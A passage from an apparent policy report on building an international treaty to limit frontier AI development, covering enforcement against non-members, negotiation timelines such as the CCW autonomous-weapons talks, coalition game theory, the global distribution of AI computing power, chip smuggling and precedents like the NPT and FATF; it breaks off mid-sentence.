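Much therefore depends on whether a model must be shown to be dangerous or shown to be safe. The researcher Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether an AI system helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers show that a model is safe. Righetti's approach could allow a dangerous model because nobody had designed the right test. Miotti and Wasil's approach might turn the treaty into a ban in practice, since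 nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe.

The institutes could pause a company only if its government had accepted the treaty. A first group such as Britain, Canada and Japan could build the testing system and agree on standards. But the United States would have to join before a pause could apply to OpenAI or Anthropic at home, and China would have to join before one could apply to DeepSeek. The trade certificates that Trager and others have proposed are one way to bring in reluctant countries.

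### Pressing the states that stay out

#### Market access

Parties can refuse to admit AI products that do not meet the treaty's standards. The EU's declaration under the Council of Europe's convention takes a similar approach by covering companies that put AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. An American developer that sells there must follow the AI Act even if the United States never ratifies the convention. This is consistent with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, because the company's duty comes from European law.

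Parties can also restrict trade with countries because they have not joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, required its parties to stop importing the chemicals it controlled from non-parties. World trade rules generally forbid discrimination between trading partners, so a coalition would have to rely on exceptions for health or national security, and the targeted country might retaliate anyway. Restricting market access also gives a coalition no leverage over a model that a company uses only internally or builds for its own country's military.

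#### Export controls

A coalition that controls the supply of chips can make access depend on good regulation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would turn existing export controls into a non-proliferation regime and support an international agency that monitors national rules. The November 2025 draft would also withhold the equipment and materials for making chips.

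Export controls give the target country a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually weaken the controls. They also work only while frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, and researchers outside the coalition could find ways to use fewer. A coalition without the United States could hardly use export controls against it, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and supply parts for the Dutch machines used to make them.

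#### Shared benefits

The November 2025 draft would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. For a country with no frontier developer, cheap and reliable computing might be worth more than the right to train a model it could not afford. Rewards are also less likely than sanctions to provoke retaliation.

But the offer is least likely to persuade the states that matter most, because a government that expects to reach superintelligence first would not trade that prospect for discounted computing. Sharing AI too generously could also spread the capabilities that the treaty is meant to contain. And since outsiders would enjoy much of the extra safety without joining, members must offer benefits that they can withhold from non-members.

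#### Sanctions

The November 2025 draft adds economic sanctions and visa bans, which affect a small country more than a large one that can retaliate. It also allows the coalition to "disrupt" superintelligence projects if needed. A treaty cannot make it lawful to attack a country that has not joined it. Under the UN Charter, military force would require the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence, and covert sabotage would usually violate the target country's sovereignty.

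Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to closed groups more generally. It argues that verification requires visibility "where the risks actually sit", and that states will not see rules as legitimate if they had no part in shaping them. The first objection is a serious problem for any coalition without China, because members could not inspect Chinese data centres without China's consent. The second is easier to answer, since the founders could offer new members a vote on thresholds and a say in how inspections work. Neither the Council of Europe's accession clause nor a two-country Executive Council offers applicants much say in either.

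## How long each route takes

The Mine Ban Treaty went from an invitation to an adopted text in eleven months. The Council of Europe's AI convention took more than twice as long to write, and it still had no legal effect in late 2026. These comparisons depend on which start date is used, and governments rarely announce when they begin work.

### The intervals compared

The table counts from an early public step towards each text. The last column shows how another reasonable start date would change the result.

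| Agreement | Start chosen | Start to adopted text | Text to legal effect | With another start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 17 days | Immediate | Almost two years from the 1999 convention on terrorist financing |
| Resolution 1540 | American draft, December 2003 | Under 5 months | Immediate | 7 months from President Bush's speech in September 2003 |
| Resolution 78/265 | American consultations, about December 2023 | About 3 months | None, as a recommendation | Over 6 months from the opening of the Assembly's session |
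| Resolution 79/325 | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | 11 months | Immediate, but only inside the UN | 22 months from October 2023, when Guterres set up the advisory group that proposed the panel |
| Hiroshima code | Leaders' summit, May 2023 | 5 months | None | 6 months from the digital ministers' meeting in April 2023 |
| Council of Europe convention | Drafting committee's mandate, January 2022 | 28 months | Not yet, after more than 30 months | 56 months from September 2019, when ministers created the preparatory committee |
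| Mine Ban Treaty | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | 11 months | 17 months | 2 years from the opening of the earlier review conference |
| Paris Call | France's Security Council meeting, 23 September 2026 | 7 weeks | None | Almost 5 months from the Évian summit |

The choice of start date matters most for resolution 1373. Negotiators had already agreed in 1999 on what a ban on terrorist financing should contain, so the Council spent its seventeen days making existing ideas compulsory. The start date of the Paris Call is the least certain, because French officials may have begun drafting well before or after the Council met.

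### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has five protocols, each with rules for a particular kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol.

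The process began in 2013, when a report by the UN investigator Christof Heyns led the parties to call a meeting of experts for the following year. After three informal meetings, they set up a formal expert group in 2016. The figures in UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* add up to 62 days of meetings for that group between 2017 and 2023, or about nine a year.

The group's main achievement in that period was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. The group met for 20 days in 2021 but adopted no substantive report. By 2023 its members had come to agree that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, though existing law already prohibited this.

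A few governments caused much of the delay. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, a handful of states blocked an approach that others were converging on, which kept it out of the outcome. In November 2023 Russia held up the rules of procedure for more than a day, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. The parties then gave the group until 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument. GCSP's *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024) reports that governments were already interpreting that mandate differently at the first meeting.

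The group finally agreed on a set of elements on 4 September 2026, partly by choosing looser wording, which left later negotiators to argue about what it covers. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon's components as "functionally integrated", while the final text has them "operating together". The chair said the new phrase meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. But EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that it could cover a sensor that only feeds data to a weapon.

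#### Pressure from the General Assembly

Large majorities in the General Assembly have tried to speed up the Geneva talks. In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons that December. It passed another in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, according to the United Nations. It passed a third in 2025 by 164 to 6, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

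The 2024 resolution led to two days of informal consultations in New York, which 96 states attended. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says in its chronology *The story so far* that a few heavily armed states had insisted on changes that confined formal work to the CCW.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot make it start negotiations. The Assembly could instead have called its own conference, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty.

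#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Governments had two proposed timetables for treaty talks on AI weapons when they arrived at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

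Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the key parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty kept making concessions through the last night. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

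The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The parties will not decide whether to make it binding until the group has finished drafting. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners had counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding text. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough.

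The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The Swiss view has some merit. In 2021 the parties had asked only for "possible measures", and "elaborate" can be a strong verb. The General Assembly used it in 2019 to launch the talks that produced the UN cybercrime convention five years later. But the Assembly had specified a convention from the start, and it let the negotiators vote if they could not reach consensus. The CCW's parties have agreed to neither. Even if they keep to their schedule, they will have a text fifteen years after they took up the subject, and a protocol would then need the consent of twenty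 states to enter into force. Their last protocol, on unexploded munitions, was adopted in 2003 and entered into force in 2006.

### What the research on other agreements found

Most statistical work on negotiating times concerns trade, because governments have made many trade agreements and often announce when talks begin. Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025) reports that American trade deals took an average of 18 months from launch to signature and 45 months from launch to implementation, based on figures compiled by the economists Freund and McDaniel. More than half of the total time therefore came after signing.

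Talks also seem to take longer with more participants. World trade rounds have consistently grown longer as more governments joined them, according to VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*. The first round had 23 participants and finished in six months, while the Uruguay Round, which ended in the 1990s with more than 100, took over seven years. But VoxEU's *Reviving WTO* warns that the causes are much less obvious than the trend. The agenda had also expanded from tariffs on goods to include services and intellectual property.

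Initial disagreement may affect whether governments start negotiating more than how long they negotiate. This was the pattern across 198 trade negotiations since 1990. It also fits the case of autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed for thirteen years without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

Rushing negotiations may also delay ratification. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (2015) reports evidence that longer trade negotiations are associated with faster ratification, possibly because negotiators have time to settle objections that would otherwise come up in parliament.

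Once a text is ready, the timing depends on domestic politics. Across 52 multilateral treaties made after the Cold War, states that had taken part in the negotiations were more likely to sign, but this did not lead to prompt ratification. The Council of Europe's AI convention has followed the same pattern so far.

Arms control would be a closer comparison for frontier AI, but it has been studied less. Onderco and Vignoli (2025) describe *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, which covers 1976 to 2020, as the first comprehensive study of how long states take to ratify such treaties. The averages from trade are therefore only a rough guide. A trade deal usually offers each side a gain it can estimate, whereas a limit on AI would require the leading countries to give something up in return for safety.

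### Are small groups faster?

The timing table gives limited support to the claim that smaller groups agree faster. The General Assembly's 193 members agreed on resolution 78/265 in about three months, while the seven G7 governments took five months to agree on the Hiroshima code. The comparison is slightly unfair to the G7 because the code is more detailed, but neither text is legally binding.

Landmines provide a better test because governments tried two venues for the same weapon in the same decade. They failed to agree on a ban under the CCW's consensus rule, but the Oslo conference of about 90 countries agreed on one in under three weeks. The conference was faster, despite its size, because most of the countries already wanted a ban and no opponent could block it.

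A small group can be very slow if its members disagree. The United States and China would be the smallest possible group for an agreement on frontier AI, and they have not started negotiating a limit. Small groups are faster when the founders can leave out governments that would object.

Even the consensus rule does not always cause delay. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, less than two years after their experts began preparing the treaty's review. The United States had dropped its opposition a few weeks before, and few armies had invested much in these weapons.

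### Precise, binding and quick

Weak texts are easier to agree on, so the speed of the quickest declarations is a poor guide to how long a real limit on AI would take. But governments have sometimes made precise, binding agreements within months.

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban entered into force that October. The three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and already had a Western draft from 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened all of them. They also left out underground tests, which would have required them to agree on inspections.

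An even more relevant example is the convention that members of the UN's nuclear agency adopted on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. It requires states to notify others of accidents whose radiation could cross a border, and it lists the information they must provide. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The drafters could work from guidelines that the agency had published the year before, and the convention did not require any government to shut down a reactor.

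The 23 participants in the first world trade round took on a difficult subject without a disaster to prompt them, and they cut 45,000 tariffs. They bargained mostly in pairs, product by product, and then extended the cuts to all participants. The American president could also lower tariffs under powers Congress had already granted, which avoided a fight over ratification.

These cases suggest that a binding duty to report serious AI incidents could be ready within a year, especially after a bad accident. A limit on training would be closer to the ban on underground nuclear tests, because each side would want inspections before it trusted the other. Governments did not agree on a ban that covered those tests until 1996.

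### Keeping a text up to date

AI can change a lot while diplomats negotiate. When work on the Council of Europe's convention began in January 2022, DeepMind's model Gopher had the best published score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, at 60%. In December 2023, five months before ministers adopted the convention, Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90%, just above the estimated score for human experts.

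This did not make the convention obsolete, because the convention contains no test scores or limits on computing power. A treaty with a precise threshold would be much more likely to become obsolete. If the negotiators had chosen 80% on MMLU in 2022 as the threshold for a dangerous model, no model would have reached it when talks began, but several would have passed it by the time the treaty was finished.

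Negotiators can reduce this problem by putting the numbers in a technical annex that the parties can change without ratifying the treaty again. For example, the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can vote by qualified majority to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the change normally binds all of them six months after they receive formal notice. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. The parties agreed on such an amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019.

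The decision rule for an annex matters as much as the annex. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, updates its control lists by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had a joint commission to deal with problems as they arose, but the commission also needed both sides to agree. By January 2023, Russia had not met the United States there since October 2021.

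A review clause is weaker, since it only requires the parties to reconsider the text on a set date. Governments that want a change can propose one then, but a party that prefers the old rule can still refuse.

An AI treaty could let a technical committee revise a computing threshold every six months. Each change would take effect unless a third of the parties objected. Governments may hesitate to accept future rules they have not seen, so the treaty could limit each revision, for instance to halving the threshold, and require a new round of ratification for anything larger.

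## How many states an AI agreement needs

Researchers describe a conflict between an agreement's breadth, meaning how many states join, and its depth, meaning how much it changes what they would otherwise do. For example, twenty governments might accept inspections of their data centres, while all 193 UN member states might agree only that AI should be safe.

### Breadth against depth

States obey most of the treaties they join. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this is mainly because states avoid deep agreements, which would be burdensome to enforce. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett thinks they may be right that most agreements are shallow, but suspects the reason is that a state can stay out of a deep agreement and still enjoy most of its benefits.

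Supporters of starting with a small group argue that few states host frontier AI development, that a small group can agree on stricter terms, and that others will join later. Supporters of a universal agreement argue that AI affects everyone, that excluded states have no reason to comply, and that development can move to wherever the rules do not apply. All six claims are at least partly true.

### A treaty that enforces itself

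No world government can force a state to join a treaty, so Barrett asks which treaties would last if states followed only their self-interest. In the simplest version of his model, each state chooses whether to make an effort, such as cutting pollution. A state that makes the effort gives up *c*, and every state, including that one, gains *b*. Because *c* is larger than *b*, no state would act alone, but all would be better off if they all acted.

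Suppose *k* states sign a treaty and make the effort. Each of them gains *kb* − *c*, which is positive only if *k* is larger than *c*/*b*. The stable coalition is therefore the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*. (If *c*/*b* is itself a whole number, members at that size only break even.)

Take 100 states, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5. Four of them join.

| States making the effort | Gain to each of them | Gain to each outsider |
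|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 96.5 | No outsiders |

If one of the four left, the other three would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so they would stop too. The state that left would then get nothing instead of 0.5, so it stays. A fifth state would get 1.5 if it joined, but it gets 4 by staying out. The coalition therefore stops at four, and the world gains 386, about 4% of the 9,650 it would gain from full cooperation.

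The coalition grows as the cost rises. At *c* = 99.5 all 100 states join, because the treaty would collapse if any of them left, but each gains only 0.5. Barrett concludes that nearly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it. He reaches this result even though he assumes that every state keeps its promises.

The model predicts that groups will be small, but it isn't an argument for keeping them small, since the four states in the example leave 96% of the possible benefit unclaimed.

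### When any single developer can cause the danger

Barrett's model suits problems like pollution, where each state's effort helps a little whatever the others do. Some dangers from frontier AI may work differently. If one uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone, stopping nine projects out of ten might not help much.

Suppose again that there are 100 states, but only two can build such a system. Preventing it is worth 100 to every state. Each of the two loses 3.5 by holding back, while the other 98 lose nothing because they have no project to stop.

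| Who holds back | Gain to a developing state that holds back | Gain to each of the other 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None does | 0 |
| One of the two | −3.5 | 0 |
| Both | 96.5 | 100 |

Suppose two of 100 states are developing AI that endangers all 100. A treaty between those two would protect every state, but a treaty without one of them would protect none, even if the other 99 joined. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

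Free-riding is also less tempting than in the pollution case. A developing state that left the agreement would expose itself to the danger again and lose 96.5. If both governments believed in the danger and could see what the other was doing, they would have good reason to comply.

Without that visibility, the agreement becomes much more fragile. Suppose holding back while its rival cheats would leave a state 200 worse off than if both had raced. The state would then need to be about two-thirds sure that its rival would comply before it made sense to hold back. It could get that confidence from inspections, but not from the signatures of the other 98 states.

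The agreement also fails if either government doubts the danger, or thinks winning the race is worth more than 96.5. Such a government would want to break out even if it were certain its rival was complying. The American government's talk of beating China suggests it is closer to this position than to the one in the table.

The table is based on the most extreme case. If each uncontrolled project had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, one state stopping its project would reduce the total risk from two projects from 19% to 10%, or by almost half. If the chance were 90% each, it would only reduce the risk from 99% to 90%. The more dangerous each project is, the smaller the share of the risk an agreement removes when one state stays outside it.

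### Where the computing power is

Frontier models need enormous numbers of advanced chips, so the location of computing power is a fair guide to which states could host a dangerous project. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for the rest of the world. 何映辰 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power was even higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%.

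Estimates of China's share vary widely because they count different things.

| What the estimate counts | China's share |
|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | About 18% |
| Computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers | About 15% |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Computing power owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% |

China's share of the chips is larger than its share of the computing power because it relies more on weaker chips, partly due to export controls. The 15% figure, from the UN's scientific panel, may be out of date, since Epoch AI gave the same share for May 2025. The lowest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out smuggled chips.

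Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as a lower bound because China publishes so little about its systems.

The United States is far ahead of China, even with generous corrections. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts only three Chinese sites among the roughly 60 largest that companies have opened or are building. But China matters more than its share suggests, because its companies have stayed within months of the American frontier. Germany, Japan and France, which once led in scientific supercomputing, now have only very small shares of the largest AI systems.

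The United States and China together have more than four-fifths of the world's recent AI computing power, so a treaty between just those two would cover far more of it than a treaty signed by every other state.

### Can a small group start?

Few states host frontier development, but many more help supply it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain, only one of which involves activity in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four involve activity in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Neither a company's nationality nor the location of an activity proves that the government controls the activity.

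Some of these positions matter much more than others. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The United States and China could sign an agreement without Taiwan, but its help would make new chips much easier to track. China's claim to the island would make that help awkward to arrange.

Small groups agree faster and on stricter terms mainly when the founders can leave out governments that would object. Five states with no frontier developer could quickly agree to ban superintelligence while giving up almost nothing, but their ban would not stop anyone from building it.

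The best argument that other states can join later comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They note that many international organisations start small and grow, and argue that founders may rationally choose this because admitting the most willing states first, and others as they become willing, can produce deeper cooperation than inviting everyone at the start.

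Suppose five states want ten, eight, six, four and two inspections a year, respectively. If all five negotiate by consensus, the least willing can hold the others to two. If the first three go ahead alone, they can settle on six. The other two can join later if they come to prefer six inspections to staying outside. If changes to the text need consensus, the new members cannot weaken it without the first three's consent.

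Gilligan (2004) objects that some of the most important economic organisations did not grow by screening their members like this. The world trade system admitted India in 1948, though it was one of the world's most protectionist states. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, and its founders wanted as many as possible. Gilligan also argues that adding members need not make an agreement shallower if they can accept different levels of obligation, as they do when each country negotiates its own tariffs.

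Giving states different obligations would suit an AI agreement well. The United States and China could accept inspections of large data centres, while Kenya promised only to report incidents and stop illegal chip sales. Kenya could then join without anyone having to weaken the inspections.

Admitting the most willing states first is harder to apply to a limit on frontier training, because the frontier developers are based in other states. The governments behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call could start a group, but they could not control most of the danger by themselves. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent, because France and China stayed out when it opened in 1968 but joined in 1992. By then, however, both had built nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their arsenals.

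### Does everyone have to be in?

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), and a serious accident could harm people in all the others. Every government therefore has a fair claim to a say in the rules, but an agreement does not need every government's signature. In the example above, the 98 states are safe without having signed anything.

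Many governments have had no say in AI initiatives outside the UN. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven of these initiatives, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 countries took part in none of them, while seven countries, all developed, took part in all of them, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. Only G7 members could have taken part in all seven, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement.

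The figure of 118 is better evidence of exclusion, but it covers only the years up to 2024. Since then, governments have created the Global Dialogue, and dozens of countries have joined the G7's Friends Group. Neither gives a country much influence over the rules.

#### What the other states want

The organisers of the July 2026 Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. At the meeting, Guterres asked for developing countries to be guaranteed access to AI.

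The ranking suggests that delegates in a negotiation among all states would spend much of their time on access and money, while a negotiation between the United States and China would probably be about chips and inspections. It does not show that poorer states are indifferent to safety, because it combines rich and poor governments, and a state can want both safety and access. Kenya and South Africa, for example, signed the Call for Control.

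Some of these states also hold principles that would make deep rules difficult. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), China worked with the Group of 77 developing countries to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference during talks on the Global Digital Compact. A government that takes those principles literally would not welcome foreign inspectors in its data centres.

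A bargain in which states accept controls in return for access to computing is still possible, but paying for it would be the difficult part. Chatham House considers a global AI fund compelling in principle but sees serious obstacles, including American cuts to UN funding. A developing country that has heard many promises of technology might reasonably ask for the computing before it accepts controls.

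#### Whether outsiders would comply

An excluded state has no legal duty to follow a treaty, but it may still do so if its officials fear the same accidents or its companies want to sell to members. It will have less reason to if the coalition's main purpose is to get ahead of it. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A coalition built for that purpose could coordinate its members' safety rules, but China would probably see any limit the coalition proposed as an attempt to keep China behind.

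### Making outsiders pay

A club can also penalise outsiders to give them a reason to join. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models a climate agreement whose members keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. It divides the world into 15 regions and tests four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, the club achieved little except with the highest tariffs, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff rather than join. The tariff also hurt outsiders less when the club had so few members, because they could sell to each other.

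In Nordhaus's example, the carbon price is $25 and every rich country except the United States has joined. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off by joining than by staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off. About 70% of that change comes from what it would gain as a member from tariffs on the remaining outsiders, and the rest from avoiding tariffs on its own exports.

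The result is encouraging for recruiting the many countries with no frontier developer. Rules on reporting incidents or tracking chips would burden them fairly little, so the threat of losing access to markets, chips or the best models could be enough to persuade them to join.

Nordhaus's model is much less encouraging for the two leading powers. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would accept the tariff rather than join, as countries do in the model when the carbon price is $100. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is hard to believe of either the United States or China. The penalty also works only if the club is large. A club that included both the United States and China could put great pressure on everyone else, but a club of middle powers would have much less leverage over those two.

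The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that trade penalties can work in practice. Barrett credits them with deterring free-riders and contrasts the protocol with the Kyoto climate agreement, which had no such penalty. But he also points out that banning the chemicals cost so little compared with the benefits that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if no others did. No leading AI power has yet shown that it sees halting frontier training as worth doing even if others don't.

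Later research allows for partial membership. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) adds a second tier of countries, which must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. In this model, the stable first tier contains only the United States and the European Union, yet global emissions cuts are four and a half times as large as they would be without coordination. First-tier countries set higher carbon prices because doing so obliges the second tier to raise its prices too.

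Payments could replace some of the penalties. *Side payments*, a study that simulates countries' decisions, finds that one or two large emitters could start a club that grows to cover a substantial share of emissions, if the global benefits of cutting emissions are about three times the costs. The payments would total tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. An AI club could offer computing in place of some of the money, as the November 2025 draft treaty proposes.

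### Can development move?

Strict rules in one country can push an activity into another. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol had to stop production of the banned chemicals from moving to countries outside the treaty. AI companies might also move their work abroad, perhaps without moving any chips. According to Epoch AI, current American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power in data centres outside China. An American company facing a limit at home could try to rent abroad too.

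The hardware is harder to replace. A frontier data centre needs a huge number of chips, and a country outside an agreement could not easily make its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the suppliers joined an agreement and tracked where their chips went, most countries could not host a large secret project for long.

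Chips can still leak through countries that neither make them nor train frontier models. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds the gap consistent with smuggling on that scale. Trade records can disagree for other reasons, so the gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. It is still a good reason to include Malaysia in an agreement, even though Malaysia would hardly be needed if only the countries developing frontier models mattered.

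A limit on frontier training would therefore need the United States and China first, then the main chip suppliers, and then the countries that host large data centres or lie on smuggling routes. That is probably one or two dozen governments now. The number would rise if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips. One draft treaty on frontier AI would already monitor any group of chips worth more than about $500,000. If a company could train a model capable of causing a catastrophe on that little hardware, almost any country could host the project, and the agreement would need nearly all of them.

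## Carrying an agreement from a small group to the whole UN

A limit on frontier training needs one or two dozen governments, which could negotiate it among themselves and then bring it to the UN for wider membership or legal force. Governments have followed a similar sequence before, for nuclear weapons, money laundering and Iran's nuclear programme.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1961 the General Assembly adopted an Irish proposal calling for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The talks took place in Geneva, in an eighteen-country disarmament committee co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. The two chairs each proposed a draft in 1965. Their main dispute was over West Germany. The United States was considering a nuclear fleet run jointly by NATO allies, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to rule it out.

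The United States gave up the fleet, and on 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on who would inspect Western Europe's nuclear industry. They completed the article in January 1968 and presented a joint draft in March.

In return for giving up the right to build nuclear weapons, countries without them won access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, and a 25-year limit on the treaty's first term. The sponsors accepted a few more changes when the Assembly debated the text that spring. On 12 June 1968 the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

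The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970, once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took on the inspections. About 190 states are now parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm it.

Most of the delay came before the superpowers agreed. Once they had identical drafts, they needed less than ten months to get the Assembly's endorsement.

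### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989, mainly to stop criminals from moving drug money through banks. Its first sixteen members were the G7 countries, eight other rich countries and the European Commission. In April 1990 it issued forty non-binding recommendations, including that governments require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

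FATF spread its standards by checking whether countries followed them. Assessors from several countries examine another country's laws, interview its officials and publish ratings. Regional bodies review countries outside FATF in the same way, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards.

In June 2000 FATF also began to name countries it considered uncooperative. Russia was among the fifteen on the first list. It passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. Listing harms a country because foreign banks become wary of its customers. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when FATF puts a country on its current "grey list".

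In July 2005, the Security Council adopted resolution 1617, which mainly concerns sanctions on al-Qaeda and the Taliban but also "strongly urges" all states to implement FATF's standards. That wording is a request, although the Council was acting under Chapter VII. By then Russia was a member of FATF and China was an observer, so neither had much reason to object.

The Council endorsed FATF's standards sixteen years after FATF began, when its reviews and lists had already done much to spread them. The case is therefore weak evidence that UN endorsement spreads a standard. The endorsement probably helped FATF answer the complaint that a club of rich countries was imposing its rules on small states that had no say in them. Adopting a standard also does not ensure that it works. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, but it rated their results in practice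 much lower.

### Iran and the reversed veto

Iran, Germany, the five permanent members of the Security Council and the European Union reached a nuclear deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium and close inspection by the IAEA in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment that nobody signed. Six days later the Security Council unanimously endorsed it in resolution 2231 and arranged to lift the UN's sanctions.

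The Western governments worried that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions. The negotiators solved this with a clause that diplomats call "snapback":

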